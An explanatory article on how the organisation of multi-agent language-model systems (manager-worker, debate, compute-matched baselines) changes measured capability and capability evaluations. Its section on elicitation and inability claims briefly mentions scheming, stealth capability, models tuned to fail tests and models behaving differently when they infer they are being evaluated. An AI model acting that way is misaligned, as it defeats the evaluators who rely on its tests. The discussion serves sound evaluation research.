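# How the organisation of multi-agent language-model systems changes measured capability

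## Why the arrangement of agents is part of a capability measurement

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models, often copies of a single one, that work on a task together by exchanging text. Each model is an *agent*, which means it runs in a loop where it reasons, uses tools such as web search or a command line, and reads the results. Developers build these systems to split up long jobs, run the parts in parallel, and have one agent check another's work.

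The arrangement of agents affects how well a system performs, even when the underlying model stays the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran nine models alone and in several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Placing the agents under a manager raised the average score on a financial-analysis benchmark from 0.349 to 0.631, but cut it from 0.568 to 0.282 on a planning benchmark that uses the game Minecraft. A test score therefore describes a model together with an arrangement. This matters most to evaluators who want to know the most a model can do, as they usually do when testing for dangerous abilities.

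### One agent, then three

One example task is to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To do research, it needs a *scaffold* (also called a harness), meaning the code, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent or a team of agents. The scaffold passes the task to the model, which outputs some reasoning and a search request, say for a list of the companies. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to a running transcript and passes the transcript back to the model, which then outputs a request for the first company's board page. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold stops the run.

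Because there are dozens of companies, the transcript eventually outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and the scaffold has to cut or summarise earlier material. Names from the first few companies may be lost. The agent may also submit a partial list with plenty of budget left.

The same task could instead be split among three agents. A manager finds the list of companies, sends half of them to each of two workers, and merges their results. Each worker has its own context window and a shorter job, and the two run at the same time. But the team can fail in ways that the lone agent could not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one arrangement in which workers see only the manager's instructions and never the original task. If the manager leaves out that the question concerns current directors, a worker can follow its instructions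 exactly and return last year's board. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress information into messages and loses some of it.

### A formal description

Kim and colleagues write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω).

- A = {a₁, …, aₙ} is the set of agents. With n = 1 the system is a single agent.
- E is the environment the agents act on, such as the web, a file system or a game.
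- C is the communication *topology*: which agents can send information to which others.
- Ω is the *orchestration policy*: the rules for dividing work, combining outputs, overriding agents and stopping.

An agent in turn has four parts: a language model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the history so far to the next action. If hₜ is the history at step t, one turn of the loop is

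αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ).

The starting history h₀ holds the task description. At each step t, the agent picks an action αₜ, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold appends both to the history. In the board-member task, α₀ might be the search for the list of companies and o₀ the page of results. The scaffold truncates the history when it outgrows the context window, whether the agent works alone or in a team.

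A *configuration* is one complete choice of topology, orchestration policy, prompts, tools, models and budget. Even with the model and budget fixed, five topologies, ten sets of prompts, four sets of tools and three stopping rules make 600 configurations.

### Connection patterns and the rules laid over them

Four topologies recur in the literature, and each corresponds to a set of links between agents.

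| Pattern | Links | In the board-member task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator only: {(aᵢ, a_agg)} | Three agents search alone and an aggregator joins their lists |
| Centralised (a star) | A manager to each worker: {(a_orch, aᵢ)} | The manager hands out companies and merges the answers |
| Decentralised (all-to-all) | Every agent to every other: {(aᵢ, aⱼ), i ≠ j} | Three agents compare lists and correct one another |
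| Hybrid | The star plus some links between workers | Workers also ask each other about directors who sit on two boards |

*Manager-worker* teams are usually arranged as a star. *Flat peer* teams are usually connected all-to-all, though peers can also communicate through a shared workspace. The density of connections affects the cost of running a team. Ten agents connected all-to-all have 90 one-way channels, while a manager with ten workers needs only 20.

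Systems with the same topology can still differ in their orchestration policy, which determines how the agents' outputs are combined, whether a manager may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and what ends the run. In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested, for example, the aggregator only concatenated the agents' outputs. An aggregator that took a majority vote would have the same links but could produce a different answer.

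Two other familiar labels, *role-based* and *debate*, name rules of this sort. In a role-based arrangement, each agent has a fixed speciality and a place in a procedure, such as a planner, an actor who carries out the steps and a rater who checks progress. A manager could direct those three, or they could pass work along a line. In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debaters usually have all-to-all links, but a moderator at the centre of a star could relay their answers instead.

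The four labels overlap, and real systems often fit more than one. The decentralised teams of Kim and colleagues are flat peers that also hold debates. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a team of five or ten peers that had identical tools and could see the full task, but one peer was the designated lead, responsible for coordinating the team and for submitting the final answer if needed. Its other team had a lead that created and instructed subagents, as in a manager-worker arrangement, but the subagents could also message one another. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. A reader could not tell which of these systems produced that figure if it were reported only as a "multi-agent score".

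### Elicitation and claims of inability

*Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance a model can give on a task, through better prompts and tools, further training, more computation and different arrangements of agents. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set the target as the capability that people could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of elicitation. It reasoned that users will try many approaches, that a thief or an employee might modify the model, and that a developer could have tuned a model to fail an evaluation's particular tests.

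METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could remove them. Some are spurious, such as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions. Others are trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes trouble on another. METR calls the rest "real" failures because they have no obvious fix. Even these may not come from the model, since METR lists crude scaffolding as a possible cause. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork it had not yet tested.

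The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a measured score and the best score the same model could reach with better elicitation. Evaluators can't measure this gap directly because they don't know the best reachable score, but they can estimate its minimum size by comparing a weaker attempt with a stronger one. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%, so the gap for the simple scaffold was at least 29 points. It is unclear how much of that difference came from organisation, since the leading scaffolds typically also used more computation, more tools or prompts written for the benchmark.

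*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% as a single agent and 84% as a team of planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault; counting those as wrong shrinks the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 28 points to 14. The single agent also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the gap may not be due to structure alone. Among the Claude models, the strongest gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

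The gap matters for safety when a developer makes an *inability claim*, arguing that a model can be treated as safe because it cannot do some dangerous task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, based on tests of the dangerous task itself, from indirect ones, based on evidence that the model lacks some skill the task requires. Both depend on the model having performed at its best during the tests.

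Google DeepMind built an indirect argument of this kind about scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not share. The argument relied on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Outside reviewers objected, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), that the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, whereas DeepMind's claim was that an internal capability was absent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case that inherits DeepMind's argument. One of the objections it leaves open, rated "high", is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth capability that the evaluated model lacked.

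### Why a tested set gives a lower bound

A success is stronger evidence about capability than a failure. If a model completes a task under any configuration, the capability exists, provided the success is genuine and not the result of a lucky guess or a memorised solution. A failure under one configuration doesn't show that the model would fail under others. For example, if a single agent loses track of half the board members, that result doesn't show what three agents would have found.

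This can be put precisely. Let μ(c) be the expected score of configuration c on a set of tasks, and let K(B) be the set of all configurations that stay within a budget B. The quantity of interest is

V(B) = max { μ(c) : c ∈ K(B) }.

An evaluator tests only some subset T of K(B). The highest value in a subset cannot exceed the highest value in the whole set, so

max { μ(c) : c ∈ T } ≤ V(B).

Suppose a single agent has an expected score of 40%, a manager with workers 55% and a debate 35%. Then V(B) is at least 55%, though an untested arrangement could still reach 70%. Testing a poor arrangement such as the debate costs money, but it cannot lower this bound, because the bound is the best score found.

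The budget belongs in the definition because arrangements use different amounts of resources. If each agent may take k steps, a single agent makes about k model calls, n separate agents make nk, and n peers who debate for d rounds make dnk. With ten steps, three agents and two rounds, these arrangements make about 10, 30 and 60 calls. Whether a team still wins when it has the same total budget as a single agent is a separate question. The best arrangement can also depend on when the test stops. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test in which agents rebuilt computer programs from their compiled versions. A team of five peers reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent took, but a lead agent with subagents finished with the highest score.

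The inequality holds for expected scores, but evaluators see only estimates of them. If ten configurations each have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested independently on 20 tasks, the best observed score will be about 67% on average, by chance alone. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on two of their six benchmarks because the runs were expensive. The highest score in a search can therefore overstate even V(B), unless the evaluator reruns the winning configuration on fresh tasks.

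Failures are some evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model with the capability shows it in a given run with probability q₁, and a model without it appears to succeed with probability q₀, then by Bayes' rule n independent failures multiply the odds that the capability is absent by ((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))ⁿ. With q₁ = 0.3 and q₀ = 0, ten failures multiply the odds by about 35. If the configuration could never bring the capability out, q₁ is also zero, and no number of failures changes the odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability, on which the evaluator can check that the procedure finds it. Even then, the estimate may not apply to the model under test, for instance if that model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated.

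*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one single-agent scaffold throughout and calls its results a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) go further and argue that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A claim that a model cannot do something needs an upper bound on its capability, which requires an extra premise about who else will search for better configurations. Clymer (2025), in *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, uses a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to stand in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team has more labour and skill than those people, its best result plausibly bounds theirs. Clymer thinks this can work for lone terrorists, but doubts that any team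 could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose scaffolds keep improving. Clymer proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance, which lets a developer respond to new dangers as long as the model stays secure on the developer's own servers. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights. For such models, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers do their elicitation testing before release and publish the result as a lower bound, along with the conditions that produced it.

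## Separating organisation from extra computation

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so if it scores higher, the gain may come from the exchange of messages or from the extra calls.

A single model can use extra computation by taking a *majority vote* over several independent answers, also called self-consistency, or by reasoning for longer before it answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be correct about 68% of the time. Voting hurts when the model is usually wrong, lowering 40% accuracy to about 32%. Many published comparisons use neither method and instead compare the team with a single *greedy* pass, in which the model answers once and always picks the most probable next token (word fragment). The measured difference can then include the effects of sampling and longer reasoning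 as well as any effect of organisation.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposed Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, a procedure for separating the effects of organisation from those of extra computation. It distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by which model calls read which outputs. A thread is a series of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. One long thread is non-communicating, and so are several threads whose answers are counted as votes by a program. A system is communicating if any call reads text from another thread, so a system in which a model reads five answers and picks the best one counts as multi-agent.

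### Six resources and four baselines

Under PACE, an evaluator records six resources for both the team and its baseline:

- reasoning tokens, which the models generate while thinking;
- total tokens, including prompts and any messages that agents read again;
- money;
- running time;
- independent samples;
- calls to external tools, such as a search engine or a program that checks answers.

The evaluator never adds these six resources together, and no comparison can hold all of them equal. Before looking at any results, the evaluator states which resources the comparison will match and marks each one as controlled, approximately matched, measured but different, or unreported. The baseline then falls into one of four categories.

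| Category | Baseline | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy pass | Whether the team beats a single answer, for whatever reason |
| B | Several independent samples, usually with a vote, with no resource verified as equal | Whether the team beats repeated sampling |
| C | A non-communicating system under the same stated limit | Whether the team wins under that limit, though perhaps not under others |
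| D | A curve of non-communicating scores across many budgets | Whether the team beats the curve at the team's own cost |

Kim and colleagues' comparisons belong in category C, for instance, because they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations.

An evaluator can credit a team with a gain only if the team outscored a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. The evaluator can rule out a gain if a baseline that used no more of any of those resources scored at least as well, because the team's budget would then have been enough to reach the same score without communication. If neither condition holds, the comparison is inconclusive.

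In a made-up case adapted from one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's, three agents exchange messages over two rounds, use 3,600 tokens and score 70%. A greedy pass scores 60% with 500 tokens, and a vote over three samples scores 68% with 1,500. The team beats the vote by two points but uses more than twice as many tokens, so this comparison can't show whether the organisation helped. If a vote over seven samples scored 72% with 3,500 tokens, that would rule out a gain. If a vote over eight samples scored only 69% with 4,000 tokens, the evaluator could credit the team with a gain over that vote, though there might still be a better way for a single agent to use 4,000 tokens.

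### Splitting a gain in two

Let p_A be the team's accuracy, p_G the accuracy of a greedy pass, and f(B_A) the best accuracy that any non-communicating system could reach within the team's budget B_A. Then

p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B_A)] + [f(B_A) − p_G].

The first bracket is the coordination part of the gain and the second is the computation part. The identity holds because f(B_A) cancels, so it does not by itself show what caused the gain. Like V(B), f(B_A) can only be bounded from below, by the best baseline measured within the budget. Substituting that baseline for f(B_A) gives an upper bound on the coordination part and a lower bound on the computation part.

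Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this split to experiments that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025, in which five agents debated over two rounds. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, accuracy averaged 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for a majority vote over five samples and 0.715 for the debate. Debate's apparent gain of 0.045 over the single run consists of +0.076 from sampling and −0.031 from coordination (the differences come from unrounded figures).

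The vote used the debaters' first-round answers, given before any of them had read the others' answers. It therefore used strictly less computation than the debate, which makes it a valid baseline for ruling out a gain from debate. On average, the rest of the debate undid part of what the first round had achieved, as can happen when agents talk one another out of correct answers. The vote matched or beat the debate in eight of the 14 pairings, and the other six are undetermined. Any debate that starts with independent answers has those answers in its logs, so an evaluator can compute this baseline without extra model calls.

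Had the debate won, a five-sample vote would have been too cheap to credit it with a gain. The number of samples that would cost as much as the debate follows from counting tokens. Suppose each sample consists of a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens, and let r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) be the answer's share of the total. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, the agents make KT calls. In every round after the first, each agent also reads K − 1 messages of length ℓ. The total is

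KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.

Dividing by the cost of one sample, c + ℓ, gives the token-equivalent number of samples:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 10 + (1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5) = 20 samples, four times the number of agents. A third round would raise it to 35. If the agents reread the whole discussion each round, including their own messages, three rounds would be equivalent to 52.5 samples. Evaluators should take r from their own logs, because messages use few tokens relative to calls when prompts are long and answers are short. Systems that use the same number of tokens can also differ in price, since providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

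### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then applied the rule to the published tables of nine studies, which cover 516 multi-agent configurations. In 356 of them (69%), a baseline with no more resources did at least as well as the team. In 51 (10%), the team beat a baseline that had at least as much of the declared resource. The remaining 109 were undetermined.

Five of the studies reported both a greedy and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 paired comparisons. Teams beat the greedy baseline in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the sampled baseline. Noise explains part of this difference, since only 15 of the 53 wins over the greedy baseline were clearly larger than chance variation.

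On average, teams in the collection scored 3.2 percentage points below a greedy pass, 5.1 points below sampled baselines and 1.2 points below resource-matched ones. These averages come from different mixes of studies, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of a stronger baseline. Comparisons on the same model and benchmark give a cleaner estimate: sampling beat the greedy pass by an average of 3.6 points. Only one study, in category D, had a positive average for teams, of 2.0 points. That average is based on two configurations, with scores read from plots at roughly comparable cost.

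The audit is weak evidence about how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. One paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and only two studies matched a resource between teams and their baselines. The audit also takes only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on software and command-line tasks, so it omits the financial-analysis benchmark on which a manager raised the score by 28 points. A statistical model fitted to the eight studies with sampled or matched baselines predicts that a new study could plausibly find that teams help on average.

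Reported gains can depend on the choice of baseline. One method beat its developers' baselines by 8.9 points but trailed the baselines used in a later audit by 2.4 points. In another comparison, a team of agents scored 96.5% against a baseline's 57.0%, but the team had access to tools that the baseline lacked.

### The case for a single context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect results like these. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team's members pass to one another. Suppose the team derives its messages from that same context, perhaps with some randomness, so that M = g(C). Mutual information, written I(Y; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality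 states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

In other words, notes on a document cannot reveal more about the answer than the document does. Tran and Kiela extend this to error rates. Take any rule for guessing the answer from the messages. An agent that holds C could generate the same messages itself, apply the same rule and make errors equally often. It might also have better rules available. So the lowest achievable error with the full context, P_e(C), can be no higher than the lowest achievable error with the messages:

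P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

This result applies to ideal predictors, which use everything in their context perfectly. Real models overlook relevant material when a context is long or noisy, which Tran and Kiela represent by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The theorem still ranks C above M, but it doesn't establish whether C̃ is more informative than M. A worker with a short, clean excerpt could therefore do better than a single agent that overlooks relevant material in a long transcript.

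The derivation also does not account for limits on computation. The text of a hard arithmetic problem determines its answer, so an ideal predictor needs no other information, but a model may need a lot of computation to find the answer. In a related theorem, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication adds no information when every agent receives the same prompt, but notes that this does not settle whether debate or voting makes better use of the same number of tokens. Only experiments can show whether communication is a good use of computation.

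The other assumption is that the messages come from the single agent's context, C. This fails when agents start with different evidence or fetch new evidence. In the task of listing board members, a worker might download pages that the manager never reads. A single agent could run the same searches, and C would then contain those pages too, but only while they fit in its context window.

### Experiments with equal thinking budgets

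Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require chaining several facts. None of the systems had tools, so the agents' messages could draw only on the question and the models' own knowledge. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had the same allowance of thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call, while a team had to divide it among its members.

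There were five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps and workers solved them in order. In the parallel team, a planner handed out subtasks, which workers solved at the same time. The role-based team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate team, two agents criticised each other's answers. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a model picked the best answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

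| Thinking-token cap | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
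| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At caps of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrinks from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is an exception, with debate beating the standard single agent at every cap, for example by 0.470 to 0.419 at 5,000 tokens. A single agent prompted to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering reached 0.455. Much of the gap may therefore come from the standard agent stopping its reasoning too soon.

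Most of the teams beat the single agent when the limit is 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela set this case aside because neither kind of system produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. Their detailed results also suggest that the teams' large advantage at this limit comes mainly from models that exceeded it. Debate led the single agent by only about 2 points for the two open models, which used almost exactly 100 tokens, but by about 14 points for the two Gemini models. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens as a single agent and 310 as a debate.

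Token counts for Gemini are unreliable. Google describes its thinking budget as a guide, not a hard cap. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent, the interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning contained only about 359. Sequential teams produced more visible reasoning than single agents for the same request. The Gemini comparisons therefore match single agents and teams on the budget requested, but nobody outside Google can tell how similar their actual computation was.

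Even with the open models, an equal token cap does not mean equal token use. Under the 10,000-token cap on FRAMES, Qwen3 used about 1,300 tokens on average as a single agent and about 4,100 in debates. By the PACE rule, this strengthens the case against the debates, which scored lower than the single agent (0.240 against 0.263) despite using more tokens. Because the single agent stopped so early, the high-budget rows of the table do not show what it could achieve if it used all 10,000 tokens.

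Tran and Kiela tested the assumption of perfect context use by corrupting Qwen3's reasoning text before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team, by 0.243 to 0.217. At 70%, the team led by 0.225 to 0.200. Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by a smaller margin, but deleting 70% did not. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is probably the closest of the four methods to the clutter of a long research transcript, did not put the team ahead either. The experiment confirms that a team can overtake a single agent whose context is badly corrupted, but random tokens are a crude substitute for the ways a working agent loses information.

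### Matched budgets and capability ceilings

A matched-budget comparison tests whether organisation itself improves the score. An evaluator estimating a model's ceiling instead needs the best score the model can reach at any budget a real user could afford. A team that wins only because it uses more computation has shown no benefit from coordination, but its score may still be the highest. Anthropic, for instance, attributes much of the advantage of its multi-agent research system to extra computation, but that is no reason to exclude the system's score from a ceiling estimate. In the experiments of Choi, Zhu and Li, the ceiling estimate would come from the vote, which had the best score, 0.747.

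A team that scores lower on average than a single agent can still solve tasks that the agent misses. Tran and Kiela compared Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent and as a sequential team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent answered 389 correctly and the team 337, but the team's correct answers included 72 that the single agent got wrong. Between them, they answered 461 questions correctly, or 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent alone. The single agent might also have answered some of those 72 on a second attempt, so an evaluator would need to test that before crediting the team with them.

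In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of raising token caps on tests in several fields. In AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. Completing a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours required at least 30 million tokens.

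AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in horizons over the past year was around 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the additional tokens. In both AISI's and METR's data, the tokens needed for a task grew nearly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, so low caps cut off the longest tasks first.

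The technical paper behind these results, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a single agent throughout, so none of the gains came from organisation. Exceeding the token budgets typical of published evaluations added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. It added only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks, whose usual budgets already run to millions of tokens, and 0.3 on a medical benchmark. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone who cannot check an answer.

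How an agent spends a fixed token budget also affects its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long run with ten separate runs that use the same total number of tokens, and counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average score from 0.417 to 0.606. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 0.625 to 0.653, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If a team of ten agents beats a single long run, the gain may therefore come from having ten fresh starts. An evaluator can check this by running ten agents that never communicate.

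Separate runs also overtook a single long run at different budgets, from about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A pilot test with a small budget can thus lead evaluators to choose an arrangement that does worse at the budget that matters, which depends on who might use the model and rises as tokens become cheaper. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases.

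## A manager with workers

Anthropic uses a manager-worker team in Research, a feature that lets its Claude models run long searches of the web and a user's documents. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains the design, using "lead agent" for the manager and "subagent" for a worker.

### One run from start to finish

For the task of listing board members, a run of Research would go roughly as follows.

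1. The manager reasons about the question and saves a plan to an external memory. The scaffold truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so the plan might otherwise disappear along with the oldest text.
2. The manager writes a brief for each worker, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. A brief might ask for the current directors of 30 named companies, taken from the companies' own websites, as a list of names with links, and exclude all other companies.
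3. Each worker starts in its own context window and runs its own loop of searches. After each result, it reasons about what is still missing and chooses the next query.
4. The worker returns a condensed list of findings. The pages it read stay behind in its own context.
5. The manager compares the findings with the plan. If some companies are missing, it can brief another worker or change its approach.
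6. The manager combines the findings into an answer, and a separate agent matches the claims to their sources.

How well the workers perform depends heavily on the manager's instructions. Anthropic at first let the manager write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a worker researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Early managers also started as many as 50 workers for simple questions.

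Anthropic responded by writing rules into the manager's prompt. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten workers. Another part of the prompt, which Willison quotes, requires the manager to start several workers at once, typically three, unless the question is straightforward. Anthropic's engineers therefore wrote much of Research's orchestration policy by hand.

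Microsoft researchers had published an open design of this kind, Magentic-One, in November 2024. Its manager directs four helpers, one each for browsing the web, reading files, writing code and running it. The manager keeps a *task ledger*, which lists known facts, facts to look up or work out, guesses, and the plan. After every step, it records in a *progress ledger* whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself or making progress, which helper should act next and what that helper should do. If progress stalls for several steps, the manager revises the task ledger and starts again with a new plan. Like Research, Magentic-One checks work centrally, but it runs its helpers one at a time instead of having them search in parallel.

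### What Anthropic's figures establish

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as manager and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored 76%. Anthropic did not publish either score, but if the test has a maximum of 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%. Anthropic gives the board-member task as an example, in which the team found the correct answers and the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

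The team also used more computation. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) divides the second figure by the first to get a ratio of 3.75 between a team and a single agent. That ratio describes typical use and may differ from the ratio on the internal test. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, says that a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

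Anthropic did not match the budgets of the systems it compared, so the 90.2% gain doesn't show that organisation helped. The multi-agent system also used a mix of two models, so the arrangement of agents was not the only other difference.

Anthropic's other well-known figure comes from BrowseComp, where token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. The team's 90.2% gain was on a different test, so we can't use the 80% figure to work out how much of that gain came from tokens and how much from organisation. Explained variance also measures how closely token use and scores moved together, which could have more than one cause. Extra tokens may find more answers, or a better arrangement may keep agents working productively for longer and so raise both token use and scores.

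### Three sources of gain and how they fail

A manager-worker team can gain from parallel work, from separate contexts and from checks by the manager. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested for these gains in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* by having agents build whole programs. They compared a single agent with a manager that could run up to 20 workers at once, and tracked each run's score against time and cost. In the main experiment, the manager and its workers all used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The tasks were drawn at random from two benchmarks, 30 from each. In NL2Repo, the agent must write a Python library that fits a written specification. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild an existing program, which it can run to compare outputs. The agents cannot see the scoring tests in either benchmark.

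Parallel work can save time when the parts are independent. After five minutes on NL2Repo, the teams passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agents passed 16.9%. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as a worker finishes it. The teams had no such early lead on ProgramBench. Its tests run the whole program, so they fail until someone has written the file that joins the modules.

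The teams' final scores were slightly higher than the single agent's. Teams scored 70.6% against 67.7% on NL2Repo, at 3.8 times the cost, and 77.4% against 76.2% on ProgramBench, at 3.2 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so a difference of this size on one task is weak evidence that one setup is better. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the workers with a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the teams scored below the single agent on both benchmarks.

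A bad division of work can cancel the benefit of parallelism. In an extra run, a manager had to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. It wrote the core itself and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different worker. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's call stack (its record of which functions are running), but no agent had provided that access. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it requires. Under this approach, different agents can research different regions, but one agent plans a feature, codes it and writes its tests.

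The manager can also become a bottleneck. In the version of Research that Anthropic described, the manager waits for a whole batch of workers to finish before it continues. If three workers need 2, 3 and 10 minutes, the batch takes 10 minutes instead of the 15 needed in sequence, but two workers are idle for most of that time. The manager also cannot redirect a worker that has gone off course until the batch ends. Anthropic says parallel workers and parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but it warns in a later guide that teams often take longer than single agents because they do much more computation.

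Separate contexts keep irrelevant material away from the agent that needs to reason. Suppose a customer-support agent must look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The full order history may take up more than 2,000 tokens, but a worker can read it and return only the 50 to 100 that matter. But the manager never sees what the worker leaves out. If a worker reports a director's name but not that the director resigns next month, the manager has no reason to look further. Anthropic calls this kind of loss a "game of telephone" and suggests that workers save their full output to files and send the manager a reference.

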